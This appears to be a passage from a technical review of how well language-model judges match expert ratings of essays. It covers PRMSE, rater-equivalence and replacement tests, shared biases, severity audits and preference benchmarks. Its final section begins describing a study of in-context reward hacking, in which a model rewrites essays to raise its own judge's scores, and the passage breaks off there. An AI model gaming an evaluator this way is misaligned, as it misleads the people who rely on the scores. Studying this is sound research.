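The standardised mean difference is the *judge–expert gap* (the judge's mean score minus the experts' mean score on the same essays) divided by the standard deviation of the human scores. The value 0.70 was chosen because its square is about 0.5, so roughly half of the variance in scores comes from the scoring model rather than error.

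However, this is the variance of the *human* scores, which includes the raters' errors, so the strictness of the first two thresholds depends on the raters. The table shows how strongly a judge's scores would need to correlate with true scores to meet each one, when researchers compare the judge with one rater at a time.

| Correlation between two raters | Needed for a correlation of 0.70 | Needed for degradation under 0.10 |
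|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | Impossible | 0.38 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

With inconsistent raters, the first threshold rejects excellent judges and the second accepts poor ones.

Noisy ratings also make the threshold for the mean difference easier to meet, because rating errors increase the standard deviation of the human scores. Suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of 1, and a judge scores essays 0.2 points too high on average. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.5, their standard deviation is 1.41, so the standardised difference is 0.14 and the judge passes. With a reliability of 0.85, the standardised difference is 0.18 and the same judge fails.

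### PRMSE

The *proportional reduction in mean squared error*, or PRMSE, compares the judge's scores with the true scores instead of the observed ones:

PRMSE = 1 − E[(S − T)²] / Var(T)

A PRMSE of 1 means the judge predicts the true scores perfectly, 0 means it does no better than giving every essay the average score, and a negative value means it does worse than that. Nobody can observe an essay's true score, but the two quantities in the formula are averages over many essays, and researchers can estimate both if two raters independently scored some of the essays.

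Suppose two experts each score the same 1,000 essays. The calculation has four steps:

1. The two scores for an essay contain the same true score, so the difference between them consists only of the raters' errors. Half the mean squared difference estimates the error variance of one rater. If the mean squared difference is 1.00, the error variance is 0.50.
2. Averaging two scores halves the error variance to 0.25. If the averages have a variance of 0.75, the true scores have a variance of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50.
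3. If the mean squared difference between the judge's scores and the averages is 0.43, then 0.25 of that is rater error, and the judge's own error is 0.18.
4. PRMSE is 1 − 0.18/0.50 = 0.64.

Without the correction for rater error, the result would be 1 − 0.43/0.75 = 0.43. The corrected value is the square of 0.80, the correlation with true scores in the earlier example.

PRMSE equals that square only if the judge's scores also have the right average and spread. Casabianca and colleagues break it into three parts:

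PRMSE = Corr(S, T)² − (mean of S − mean of T)²/Var(T) − (SD(T) × Corr(S, T) − SD(S))²/Var(T)

The second part penalises a judge for scoring too high or too low on average. If the judge in the example gave every essay an extra half point, its correlation would still be 0.80, but its PRMSE would fall from 0.64 to 0.14.

The third part penalises a judge for spreading its scores too widely or too narrowly, so the stretching that Vaughn and Justice described can raise QWK while lowering PRMSE. In the example, stretching the judge's scores to match one expert's spread raises its QWK with that expert from 0.48 to 0.57 but lowers its PRMSE from 0.64 to 0.26. The choice of statistic depends on how people will use the scores, because without the stretching the judge would rarely give a very high or very low mark.

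This scaling also affects how the judge compares with a human rater. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests checking whether a judge's PRMSE is comparable to a second human rater's. In the worked case, a single expert's raw scores have a PRMSE of 0 because the error variance is as large as the true-score variance. Moving each of the expert's scores halfway towards the average would raise the PRMSE to 0.50. Comparing a scaled judge with an unscaled expert would therefore make the judge look much better than it is.

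Casabianca and colleagues report results for a school English test question that asked pupils to describe a picture. Raters scored the answers from 0 to 2, and two raters' scores correlated at 0.823. The automated scores averaged 1.42, compared with 1.43 for the first rater, and had an estimated correlation of 0.993 with the true scores. The PRMSE was 0.986, which is 0.993 squared, so differences in average or spread between the automated and true scores added almost no error. However, a short picture description is much easier to score than an essay.

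### How far PRMSE can be trusted

In the simulation by Loukina and colleagues, PRMSE varied much less with the choice of raters than the uncorrected measure did. For a system whose true value was 0.80, the uncorrected measure ranged from 0.43 to 0.71, while PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82.

However, a precise PRMSE estimate requires many double-scored essays. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000, or perhaps 500 if the raters correlate above 0.65. Precision depends on this number rather than on the share of all essays that are double-scored. With only 100 double-scored responses and inconsistent raters, some estimates were around 1.6, although the real value can't exceed 1. The 24 essays that both tutors scored in the study by Bai and colleagues would be far too few. Tian and colleagues had between 110 and 128 English responses for each language model they tested, so they could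 probably tell a PRMSE of 0.2 from one of 0.9, but small gaps between models are weak evidence of a real difference.

PRMSE also has no generally accepted threshold. Tian and colleagues treat values above 0.75 as acceptable and values below 0.50 as inadequate for practical use. Casabianca and colleagues warn that thresholds for other statistics don't carry over to PRMSE. They mention an item with a PRMSE of 0.25 but a QWK of 0.86 and a standardised mean difference of 0.01.

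That conflict is larger than the formulas allow. With a QWK of 0.86 and almost no difference in means, PRMSE should be at least 0.43 if both statistics were computed from the same scores and ratings. Perhaps they came from different samples, or the item had too few double-scored responses. Such a conflict is a reason to check the data before deciding which number to believe.

### How many raters a judge is worth

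A PRMSE of 0.64 may mean little to someone deciding how many examiners to hire. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) proposes a more practical figure, *rater equivalence*, the size of the human panel that would do as well as the judge.

To calculate a judge's rater equivalence, researchers set aside one rater's scores as the reference. They combine the scores of one, two, three or more of the other raters, then measure how well each panel and the judge predict the reference. They repeat this with other raters as the reference. Larger panels predict better, and the judge's rater equivalence is the panel size that matches its performance. In one of Resnick and colleagues' illustrations, the rater equivalence is 1.96, so the system was better than one rater and very slightly worse than two.

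If correlation is the measure and the panel's score is an average, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the answer directly:

rater equivalence = ρ²/(1 − ρ²) × (1 − r)/r

Here ρ is the judge's correlation with true scores and *r* is the correlation between two raters. A judge with ρ = 0.80 is equivalent to 4.0 raters if *r* is 0.31, 1.8 if *r* is 0.50, 0.8 if *r* is 0.70, and 0.3 if *r* is 0.85. An advertised claim that a judge "equals four experts" could therefore be true mainly because the experts were inconsistent. Resnick and colleagues point out that combining the panel's scores poorly also inflates the number of raters a judge appears to equal, because the human panels then do worse than they should.

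Resnick and colleagues also argue that researchers should usually compare a judge with each rater separately and average the results, instead of comparing it with the majority vote. Suppose ten experts each pass or fail two essays. Nine pass the first and six pass the second, but the judge fails both. Scoring the judge against the majority vote counts the two mistakes equally. But the judge agrees with 10% of the experts on the first essay and 40% on the second, so when it is compared with each expert, the more obvious mistake lowers its score more.

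The argument doesn't apply where an objective fact settles each case and all mistakes do equal harm. A missed tumour is just as harmful to the patient whether most radiologists would have seen it or only a few. Essay grading rarely meets both conditions. When scores are numerical and judges are compared by squared error, the choice of reference doesn't change their ranking, because using single raters as the reference adds the same error variance to every judge's result.

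### The alternative annotator test

Researchers who need only a yes-or-no decision on whether a language model can do the work of a human rater can use the test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025). It holds out one human rater at a time and checks whether the model's ratings or the held-out rater's are closer to those of the remaining raters.

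Three experts scored the essay from the first section 5, 7 and 8, and the AI judge scored it 9. For each held-out expert, the table gives the typical distance (the root mean square) from the other two experts' scores.

| Held-out expert | Other experts | Expert's distance | Judge's distance | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 and 8 | 2.55 | 1.58 | Judge |
| 7 | 5 and 8 | 1.58 | 2.92 | Expert |
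| 8 | 5 and 7 | 2.24 | 3.16 | Expert |

Researchers repeat this for every essay. For each expert, they calculate the share of essays on which the judge was at least as close as the expert, and the share on which the expert was at least as close as the judge, so a tie counts for both. The judge "wins" against that expert if its share is significantly higher than the expert's share minus an allowance, ε. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the experts after researchers correct for running several tests at once.

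The allowance reflects the lower cost of using a model. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 when the human raters are experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers, because expert time is the most expensive, so the test is most lenient when the humans are experts. If there are no ties, a judge that is closer than the expert on 45% of essays and further away on 55% will pass given enough essays, because 0.45 is greater than 0.55 − 0.2. A judge that passes is therefore good enough given its lower cost, but may still be worse than an expert.

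The test also does not measure how large each error is. A judge that is slightly closer than the expert on 60% of essays and three points further away on the other 40% would win easily. Reporting the mean squared error as well would be sensible for essays.

The test by Calderon and colleagues needs much less data than PRMSE. They recommend at least three raters and 50 to 100 items, although the test typically needed 100 to 150 items when the allowance was 0.1. With three raters, the judge has to beat at least two of them to pass.

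In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) developed a version for data in which different raters scored different items, as is common with essays. They repeatedly draw three human ratings for each item, replace one with the model's, and compare Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The model passes if they can be confident that disagreement (1 − alpha) rises by less than 10%. For example, if alpha is 0.60 with only human ratings, it has to stay above 0.56 when the model's ratings are included.

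In simulations with 200 items and known correct labels, this test passed 98% of models that were more accurate than the human raters and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. About 100 items were often enough. On real data, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations, and the result depended mainly on the task. Passing on summaries or restaurant reviews is therefore weak evidence that a model would pass on essays.

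### What to report with a judge's score

Both replacement tests compare the judge with whichever raters the researchers chose. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could choose weak raters to help a model pass. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that even a model answering at random began to pass when the human alpha fell below 0.1, because the permitted loss grows with human disagreement. They recommend using their test only when alpha is at least 0.2 and always reporting the result with human agreement.

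Calderon and colleagues also ask researchers to describe the raters' expertise, training and instructions, explain their choice of ε, and report results for every model they compare. For essays, readers need to know whether the reference was one expert's score or an average, and how many essays had more than one rating. A correlation of 0.70 is impressive against a single rater with a reliability of 0.5, but less so against the average of nine such raters.

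### When judges and raters make the same mistakes

The attenuation formula and PRMSE both assume that the judge's errors are unrelated to the raters' errors. Resnick and colleagues show what can happen when this assumption fails, using an example that also applies to essays. Suppose 100 essays each deserve either a pass or a fail, and the experts' decisions are right for 90 of them. A perfect judge would agree with the experts on those 90. Another judge might repeat all ten of the experts' mistakes and disagree with them on ten of the essays they got right. It would also agree with the experts on 90 essays, but would be right on only 80. To tell these judges apart, we need to know whether each judge repeats the experts' mistakes, as well as how often the experts make them.

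Some of the errors a judge shares with human ratings are specific to one rater. If developers train a judge on one expert's scores and test it against the same expert, the judge may have learned that expert's habits. Suppose the judge's scores correlate at 0.80 with the true scores, but also at 0.10 with the expert's errors. If the expert's scores have a reliability of 0.5, the measured correlation is 0.64, and correcting for attenuation gives 0.90 instead of 0.80. Testing against different experts, and making sure they don't use AI tools, would remove most of this problem.

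Using new experts doesn't remove a bias that all the experts share, such as a taste for length or polished language, because a shared bias is part of the true score. An AI judge with the same bias therefore scores higher.

The table uses the earlier invented example, in which quality accounts for 0.21 of the variance in experts' scores and a taste for long essays, unrelated to quality, accounts for another 0.10. It compares three judges with another expert, with all their scores rescaled to give the best PRMSE.

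| Scorer | Correlation with one expert | Correlation with true scores | PRMSE | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that measures only quality | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Judge that copies the experts' shared preferences | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Judge that measures only length | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Another expert | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

The judge that measures quality perfectly scores lower than the one that copies the experts' bias. Even a program that only counts words "exceeds human agreement" (0.32 versus 0.31) and has a rater equivalence of 1.06. Given enough essays, it would also pass Omar and colleagues' test, because replacing one expert on a panel with the program would slightly increase the panel's agreement. When Omar and colleagues simulated one kind of shared bias, fewer than 5% of the less accurate models passed, but they acknowledge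 that their test can't detect errors a model shares with the human raters.

One way to check whether the judge and the experts both reward length itself is to compare their ratings only among essays of similar length. In the example, the word counter's correlation with an expert would drop from 0.32 to zero, while the correlation for the judge that measures quality would rise slightly, from 0.46 to 0.48. With real essays, this check can also remove differences in quality, because a longer essay may be better for having more evidence.

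To test whether the judge and the experts share a bias toward polished language, researchers could have an editor correct the language of some essays without changing their arguments, then have the judge and the experts score both versions for content alone. If the judge's and the experts' content scores increase by a similar amount, they probably share the bias. Some of the increase may be legitimate, though, since clearer sentences can make an argument easier to follow.

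## How closely current AI judges match expert ratings

AI judges often rank student essays roughly as human raters do but give them very different scores. The most detailed evidence comes from *LLM Judges as Raters*, a preprint by the independent researcher Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli, dated August 2026. Twelve language models scored 977 student essays in Portuguese, and eleven of those models also scored 1,400 in English. Each model scored each of its essays at least three times. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting the data.

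The Portuguese essays are practice answers for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which awards up to 200 points on each of five criteria, for a maximum of 1,000. The English essays answer four ASAP prompts, and two trained raters scored each essay.

### Similar rankings, different scores

On the Brazilian essays, every judge's scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, but the judges' average scores differed by as much as 219 points. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the humans, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them. Someone who chose a judge by its correlation would miss this difference. Llama 4 Maverick had the same correlation as Sonnet 4.6, 0.53, but averaged only 40 points below the humans.

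On the ASAP essays, the two trained raters' averages differed by about 1% of the scoring range. The strictest and most lenient of the eleven AI judges differed by 15% to 33%, depending on the prompt, and every judge was stricter than the raters on every prompt. This comparison favours the humans, because eleven judges will usually spread further apart than two raters. But when Sunkavalli compared standard deviations, the judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters'. That ratio may be too high, because if ASAP's "first rater" and "second rater" were two teams, individual differences in severity would have averaged out within each team.

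The correlations are moderate partly because human raters are inconsistent. Across the ASAP prompts, the best judges' correlations with one rater ranged from 0.51 to 0.69, while a second rater's correlations with the first ranged from 0.62 to 0.77. On the prompt that asked for a long narrative, the best judge agreed with the first rater more closely than the second rater did (0.69 against 0.62). After correction for attenuation, the judge's correlation with true scores on that prompt is 0.88, and a single rater's is 0.79.

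A judge's severity may also depend on how good the essay is. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. However, random error in the human scores would produce a similar pattern, because an unusually high human score is probably higher than the essay deserves. To rule this out, Sunkavalli sorted the ASAP essays by one rater's scores and compared the judges with the other rater. The judges still scored weak essays too high and strong essays too low on two prompts, but the pattern disappeared on a third and reversed on the fourth. Subtracting a constant from a judge's scores will therefore work better for some essay tasks than for others.

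### Version changes

Sunkavalli also compared five older models with their successors on the Brazilian essays.

| Change of model | Change in average score | Change in QWK (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
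| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

The newer models ranked the essays at least as well as the older ones. In all five cases, the correlation with the human scores stayed the same or rose by up to 0.03. But if a school had replaced Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, its average score would have fallen by 133 points even if its pupils wrote as well as before.

QWK clearly changed in four of the five cases, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that it would stay nearly constant while severity shifted and that anyone monitoring only agreement would therefore miss the change. QWK is still a poor way to monitor severity, since it doesn't show whether the judge became stricter or more lenient. Having both versions of the judge score the same essays is a more direct check. With 20 essays, this detected each of four shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift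 took about 100 essays.

All the models ran on one hosting platform, so part of a shift could come from the software that runs the model. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 partway through the study, so only eleven models scored the English essays.

### Repeated scoring

Averaging several scores from the same judge makes the result more stable but hardly more accurate, because it reduces only the random variation between repeats. In Sunkavalli's generalizability analysis of the Brazilian essays, when judges score the same essay, this random variation contributes a variance of 1,880, compared with about 4,290 from differences in the judges' severity and 3,470 from their differing opinions of particular essays.

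Together, these figures imply that a single score typically differs by 98 points from the average score of an unlimited number of such judges. Averaging unlimited repeated scores from one judge would remove only the random error and reduce the difference to 88 points, while averaging one score from each of three judges would reduce it to 57. But averaging across judges can't remove an error they share, and the twelve judges together scored these essays almost 90 points lower on average than the humans did.

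Much of the random variation can also be avoided by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. A temperature of zero removed 38% to 100% of the variation between repeats, depending on the judge, and moved average scores by at most 9 points.

Sunkavalli's pre-registered accuracy test compared the judges' errors with the differences between the two ASAP raters. Even the best judge's typical error was larger than the raters' typical difference on three of the four prompts. The gap was widest on a prompt scored from 0 to 12, where the best judge was typically off by 3.54 points and the two raters typically differed by 1.88.

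### Calibration on anchor essays

Severity is easier to correct than random error. A user can have a judge score some *anchor essays*, which humans have already scored, and then subtract the average difference from the judge's other scores. Sunkavalli tried this on the Brazilian essays after seeing the main results. The judges' typical error on new essays fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchors and 160 with 100. Adjusting the spread of the scores as well reduced it to 154.

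These errors are still large. Sunkavalli reports that 133 points equal 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores, so one standard deviation is about 180 points. Giving every essay the average human score would therefore produce a typical error of about 180 points, slightly smaller than the uncorrected judges' errors. Part of the remaining error comes from noise in the human scores. If their reliability were 0.70, a judge that reproduced every true score would still miss the human scores by about 99 points.

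Calibration made a bigger difference to pass/fail decisions. With a pass mark of 600 and no calibration, 56% of all essays passed with the human markers but failed with Nova Lite. Calibration on 100 anchors cut this to 10% but raised the share that wrongly passed from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result.

### Null results

Correcting for severity did not clearly change which judges agreed best with the humans. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's severity on half of the essays, corrected its scores on the other half, and ranked the judges by QWK before and after. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest swap was only 0.029. With 66 pairs to compare, random corrections could produce swaps of up to about 0.107, so the test could detect only swaps larger than that. Since the top five judges were within 0.031 of one another, this is weak evidence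 that severity doesn't matter for choosing a judge.

Sunkavalli regards it as an open question whether the judges show more halo than trained raters. The planned comparison suggested that they show slightly more, but it compared judges on the Portuguese essays with humans on the English ones. When the judges scored the same English essays on the same criteria as the raters, no judge showed more halo than the more affected human. In a separate test with six cheap models, asking for each criterion in a separate request roughly halved the median halo, from 0.31 to 0.16.

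### Limits of the audit

Sunkavalli is the preprint's only author. Nobody independent can confirm when the study was pre-registered, because Sunkavalli kept the record in a private version history and uploaded the files to a public repository only after collecting the data. Others can still check the calculations using the released scores and code.

The human scores for the Brazilian essays come from websites that mark practice essays. The collection gives one set of scores per essay without saying who gave them or how many markers there were, so we don't know whether Sonnet 4.6 was 189 points too strict by the standards of official examiners. The spread of 219 points doesn't depend on the human scores, because it compares the judges with one another. But because we don't know how reliable the markers were, we can't work out how much their errors lowered the correlations.

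The wording of the instructions also matters. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the Portuguese rubric, the stricter judge in each pair remained the stricter one in about 94% of pairs, compared with 78% for the English rubric. The judges had to answer within 100 tokens (words or parts of words), which left no room to reason about the essay before scoring it. The panel included no models from OpenAI or Google, and its newest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, have since been superseded.

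AI judges don't always differ greatly from experts in severity. *Judging the Judges*, a conference paper on a school English assessment, found that a language model matched a human expert's overall severity. But the model was more lenient than the expert on the development of ideas and stricter on language conventions, so the overall match hid differences in what it rewarded. The match is consistent with the audit, in which Nova 2 Lite was also close, at only 23 points from the human average.

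### Other studies of student essays

Published results range from no agreement to almost perfect agreement. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025. Most reported a QWK or correlation between 0.30 and 0.80, but QWK values ranged from −0.10 to 0.97. The reviewers did not calculate an overall average because the studies used different statistics and some reported only their best result. Reporting only the best result can inflate agreement. For example, if a study tries 20 prompts that each have a true QWK of 0.50, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.05, the highest estimate will be about 0.59 on average.

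Four more recent studies show how much the design matters. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) tested six GPT and Llama models, the newest being GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Scout. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested five open-weight models. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues, 2025) used essays from an Italian master's course in psychology. *Comparing English Essay Scoring*, a conference paper, used essays by non-native English writers.

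| Study | Essays | Human reference | Agreement with AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathew and colleagues | 3,352 from two ASAP tasks | Two raters, QWK 0.72 | QWK 0.01 to 0.30, correlation 0.11 to 0.57 |
| Mathew and colleagues | 1,917 by university learners of English | One score per essay | QWK 0.12 to 0.34 |
| Kucia and colleagues | 24,728 from ASAP 2.0, overall score | Consensus scores | QWK 0.12 to 0.60 |
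| Kucia and colleagues | 6,482 by learners of English, six criteria | Consensus scores | QWK 0.07 to 0.32 |
| Gaggioli and colleagues | 67 by psychology students | Two raters, agreement unknown | QWK −0.04 to 0.02 |
| *Comparing English Essay Scoring* | 1,244 by non-native writers | Human overall scores | Correlation 0.58 for ChatGPT-4o |

### Why agreement varies

Some of the variation comes from the choice of statistic. On the first ASAP task, Llama 3 had a correlation of 0.57 with a human rater but a QWK of 0.30. If its scores were as spread out as the rater's, their averages would have to differ by 1.3 standard deviations to produce that gap. Mathew and colleagues conclude from the low QWK that agreement is weak, which is true of the raw scores, but the correlation suggests that calibration could recover much of the lost agreement.

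The range of essay quality also affects agreement. The Italian students' essays averaged 26.3 out of 30, with a standard deviation of only 2.2, so there was little variation for a judge to detect. The judges' scores varied even less. GPT-4's had a standard deviation of 0.7 and averaged 1.4 points above the human scores, so its QWK could not have exceeded 0.42 even if it had ranked the essays perfectly. Its correlation with the human scores was also close to zero, although 67 essays are too few to reliably detect a true correlation of 0.2. Gaggioli and colleagues also couldn't calculate how well the two human raters agreed, because nobody had recorded which rater gave which score. If the raters agreed poorly, even a good judge would have matched their scores poorly.

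A more detailed prompt can improve one kind of scoring and worsen another. When Kucia and colleagues replaced a short prompt with the full rubric, Llama 3.1 70B's QWK for overall scores rose from 0.53 to 0.60. On the essays scored on six separate criteria, the same change lowered QWK from 0.32 to 0.24, possibly because the model had to apply six long definitions at once. QWK was lower for the separate criteria with either prompt, so a judge's result for overall quality is weak evidence about its feedback on grammar or cohesion.

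AI judges and human raters also seem to reward different qualities. Mathew and colleagues found that the models tended to overrate short, underdeveloped essays that answered the question, and to underrate well-developed essays with small language errors. A grammar checker flagged errors in every essay that human raters had given the top score, so the raters had evidently tolerated them. Kucia and colleagues likewise found the models particularly harsh on grammar and conventions. Calibrating the overall score can't fix this, because the judge would still put some essays in the wrong order.

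Newer and larger models did not consistently agree better with humans. On the first ASAP task, GPT-5 mini had a lower QWK than GPT-4.1, and Llama 4 Scout had a lower QWK than Llama 3. In the study by Kucia and colleagues, the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 did slightly worse than the 70-billion-parameter version. These results are a reason to test each new judge, but they don't show that the latest models are no better, because the comparisons are mostly between older or smaller models.

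AI judges also disagree with one another more than trained human raters do. Song and colleagues compared seven models from 2023 to 2025. The reliability of a single model's score was 0.54 for stories and 0.65 for emails, while a single human's was 0.75 and 0.85. These figures measure consistency among models and among humans, not agreement between the two. For emails, the average of one human and one AI judge was more reliable than the average of one human and two AI judges, because with two AI judges, the AI scores made up two-thirds of the average.

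### Preferences between texts

Comparing two texts avoids the problem of severity, but AI judges have done poorly at such comparisons when the texts have no obvious faults. For *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) built WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts. Language models wrote all the texts, which range from poems and stories to speeches and argumentative essays. An automatic screen removed texts with serious grammatical or factual errors. Eleven annotators, who had experience judging creative writing and received eight hours of training, then scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3.

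On average, the 14 general-purpose AI judges picked the annotators' preferred text 53.9% of the time across both languages and 55.5% of the time on the English pairs alone. Guessing would give 50%. The best result came from RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a small reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing, which reached 81.8% on the English pairs and 73.3% on the Chinese ones.

Ying and colleagues describe the AI judges as no better than chance, which is true of their average but not of every judge. On 1,200 pairs, guessing would usually score between 47% and 53%. Doubao 1.5 Pro, a ByteDance model, scored 68.7% on the English pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.7%. OpenAI's o3 scored only 42.0% on the Chinese pairs, where guessing would usually score at least 46%. Perhaps o3 consistently chose writing with some quality that the annotators disliked, though unusable answers counted as errors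 could also have lowered its score.

Their conclusion that judging style requires explicit reasoning also rests mostly on one model. Two other reward models of the same kind scored 56.8% and 62.5% in English, and general-purpose judges that reasoned before answering did no better than the rest. The large differences in scores between genres are also partly noise. One reward model scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and another scored 81.8%, but nearly all the scores in that category are multiples of one-eleventh, so these are probably 2 and 9 correct answers out of 11.

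Length may not be fully controlled either. In the English pairs, the standard deviation of length was 1,802 for the preferred texts and 593 for the rejected ones. These would be similar if the texts in each pair were closely matched in length.

### What filtering does to accuracy

Ying and colleagues kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point. The agreement rule excludes a pair only when at least one annotator gave both texts the same score, since otherwise two of the three would always agree. Together, the two rules remove many pairs that experts would find close.

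Filtering like this raises a judge's accuracy without making the judge any better. Suppose that half of 1,000 pairs are clear, with 90% of experts preferring the same text, and the other half are close, with only 60% doing so. An AI judge picks the text that most experts prefer in 85% of the clear pairs and 55% of the close ones. Its accuracy then depends on how the researchers choose the labels:

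| Correct answer | Pairs kept | AI judge's accuracy | Accuracy of a new expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert's choice | 1,000 | 64.5% | 67.0% |
| Majority of three experts | 1,000 | 67.3% | 70.4% |
| Choice of three experts who all agree | 505 | 76.0% | 80.3% |

Using the experts' majority label raises the judge's measured agreement a little because it corrects some mistaken labels. Keeping only the pairs on which the experts were unanimous raises it much more, mainly because this removes 72% of the close pairs but only 27% of the clear ones. The judge's 76% is therefore not an estimate of how often it would agree with an expert about two ordinary drafts.

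Human performance has to be measured with experts who took no part in the filtering. In the example, each of the original three experts would score 100% on the unanimous pairs, while a new expert would score 80.3%. Compared with the original three, a score of 76% looks much further below human performance than it is.

Disagreement among experts can't easily explain the low average of 53.9% on WritingPreferenceBench, because Ying and colleagues had removed many disputed pairs. The 81.8% is harder to interpret, since the same reward model would probably do worse on unfiltered pairs. On the other hand, the screen for errors made the test harder by removing texts with obvious faults. The benchmark is therefore more useful for comparing judges on the same pairs than for predicting how often they would be right in practice. Since all its texts are machine-written, it also can't show whether a judge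 prefers machine writing to experts' writing.

### Reddit votes and expert edits

LitBench, another benchmark for creative writing, takes its labels from Reddit votes. Ying and colleagues object that votes also reflect popularity and timing, since a story can get more votes because more people saw it. If two-thirds of the labels reflected readers' real preferences and the rest were random, even a judge that always picked the story readers preferred would score only 83%. High accuracy on LitBench is therefore weak evidence that a judge agrees with experts, though the votes are useful for learning what the public likes.

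The Writing Quality benchmark counts each passage edited by an expert as better than the original. The two versions usually share their subject and argument, so the judge has to compare the writing itself. But a judge could also score well by recognising that a human had revised a machine's prose, even if it couldn't tell a good revision from a bad one. Testing it on edits by the same experts that made the writing worse would show whether it can tell the difference.

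Accuracies on these benchmarks and WritingPreferenceBench are not directly comparable because the text labeled as better is a popular story in one, an expert's revision in another, and the text that trained annotators scored higher in the third. A judge that did well on all three would be more convincing than one with a very high score on only one.

### Newer judges and longer texts

LongJudgeBench, from *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), tests judges on longer texts, which average about 9,250 tokens. The judges included GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6. For creative writing, the benchmark reuses 263 pairs of texts from WritingPreferenceBench, so it adds newer judges but no independent evidence about expert taste. The judges averaged 57.7% on these pairs, and GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%.

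Chen and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, which reveals how often a judge picks whichever text is in a particular position. A judge that does this is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it scores exactly 50% on those pairs. If ties and failed answers are rare, we can work out its accuracy on the rest:

| Judge | Overall accuracy | Choice changed with the order | Implied accuracy on the other pairs |
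|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 57% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 61% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 63.9% | 21.3% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |

Kimi K2.6 was the most consistent of these judges but not very accurate. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its choice on most pairs when the order was reversed, but seems to have been right about 72% of the time when its choice stayed the same. Researchers who use such a judge should run each pair in both orders and treat contradictory answers as ties. They would get fewer verdicts, but a larger share would match the annotators' preferences.

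Giving the judges a rubric raised their average on creative writing only from 57.7% to 57.8%, but on one set of Chinese research reports it raised the average from 55% to 71%. Checking whether a report covers what the rubric requires is probably easier than deciding which of two competent stories is more original.

LongJudgeBench reports an average accuracy of 56% across all its tasks and settings. Chen and colleagues compare this with 50% for guessing, but on some tasks that comparison is too harsh on the judges, because a judge counts as wrong if it fails to answer or if it gives two reports the same score when the experts preferred one.

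AI judges still make some serious mistakes on longer texts. In one case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of its molecules was uncertain. The response was about 12,000 tokens long but had only a few sentences about the uncertain orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

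## Reward hacking measured with expert ratings

A judge's mistakes do more harm when a language model is rewriting its text to raise that judge's scores, because each rewrite can add more of whatever the judge overrates. Pan and colleagues tested whether this happens with essays by having people score every draft.

### Five rounds of editing

One language model played both author and judge. The prompts gave both roles the same rubric and did not tell either that the other was a language model. Each essay went through the same cycle:

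1. The judge scored the current draft on four criteria and overall, and suggested improvements.
2. The author rewrote the essay in response.
3. The new draft went back to the judge, until the author had made five revisions.

The experiment started with 23 personal essays for college applications, written by people in 2019 or earlier, so language models are unlikely to have helped with them. All the optimisation took place inside a conversation, without retraining the model, and Pan and colleagues call the result *in-context reward hacking*.

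The researchers also varied how much of the earlier conversation each role could see. The author and the judge could each see either the last round or the last three, which made four settings. With 23 essays per setting, each model produced 92 trajectories, or sequences of six drafts that start from the original essay. The models were the 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### The annotators

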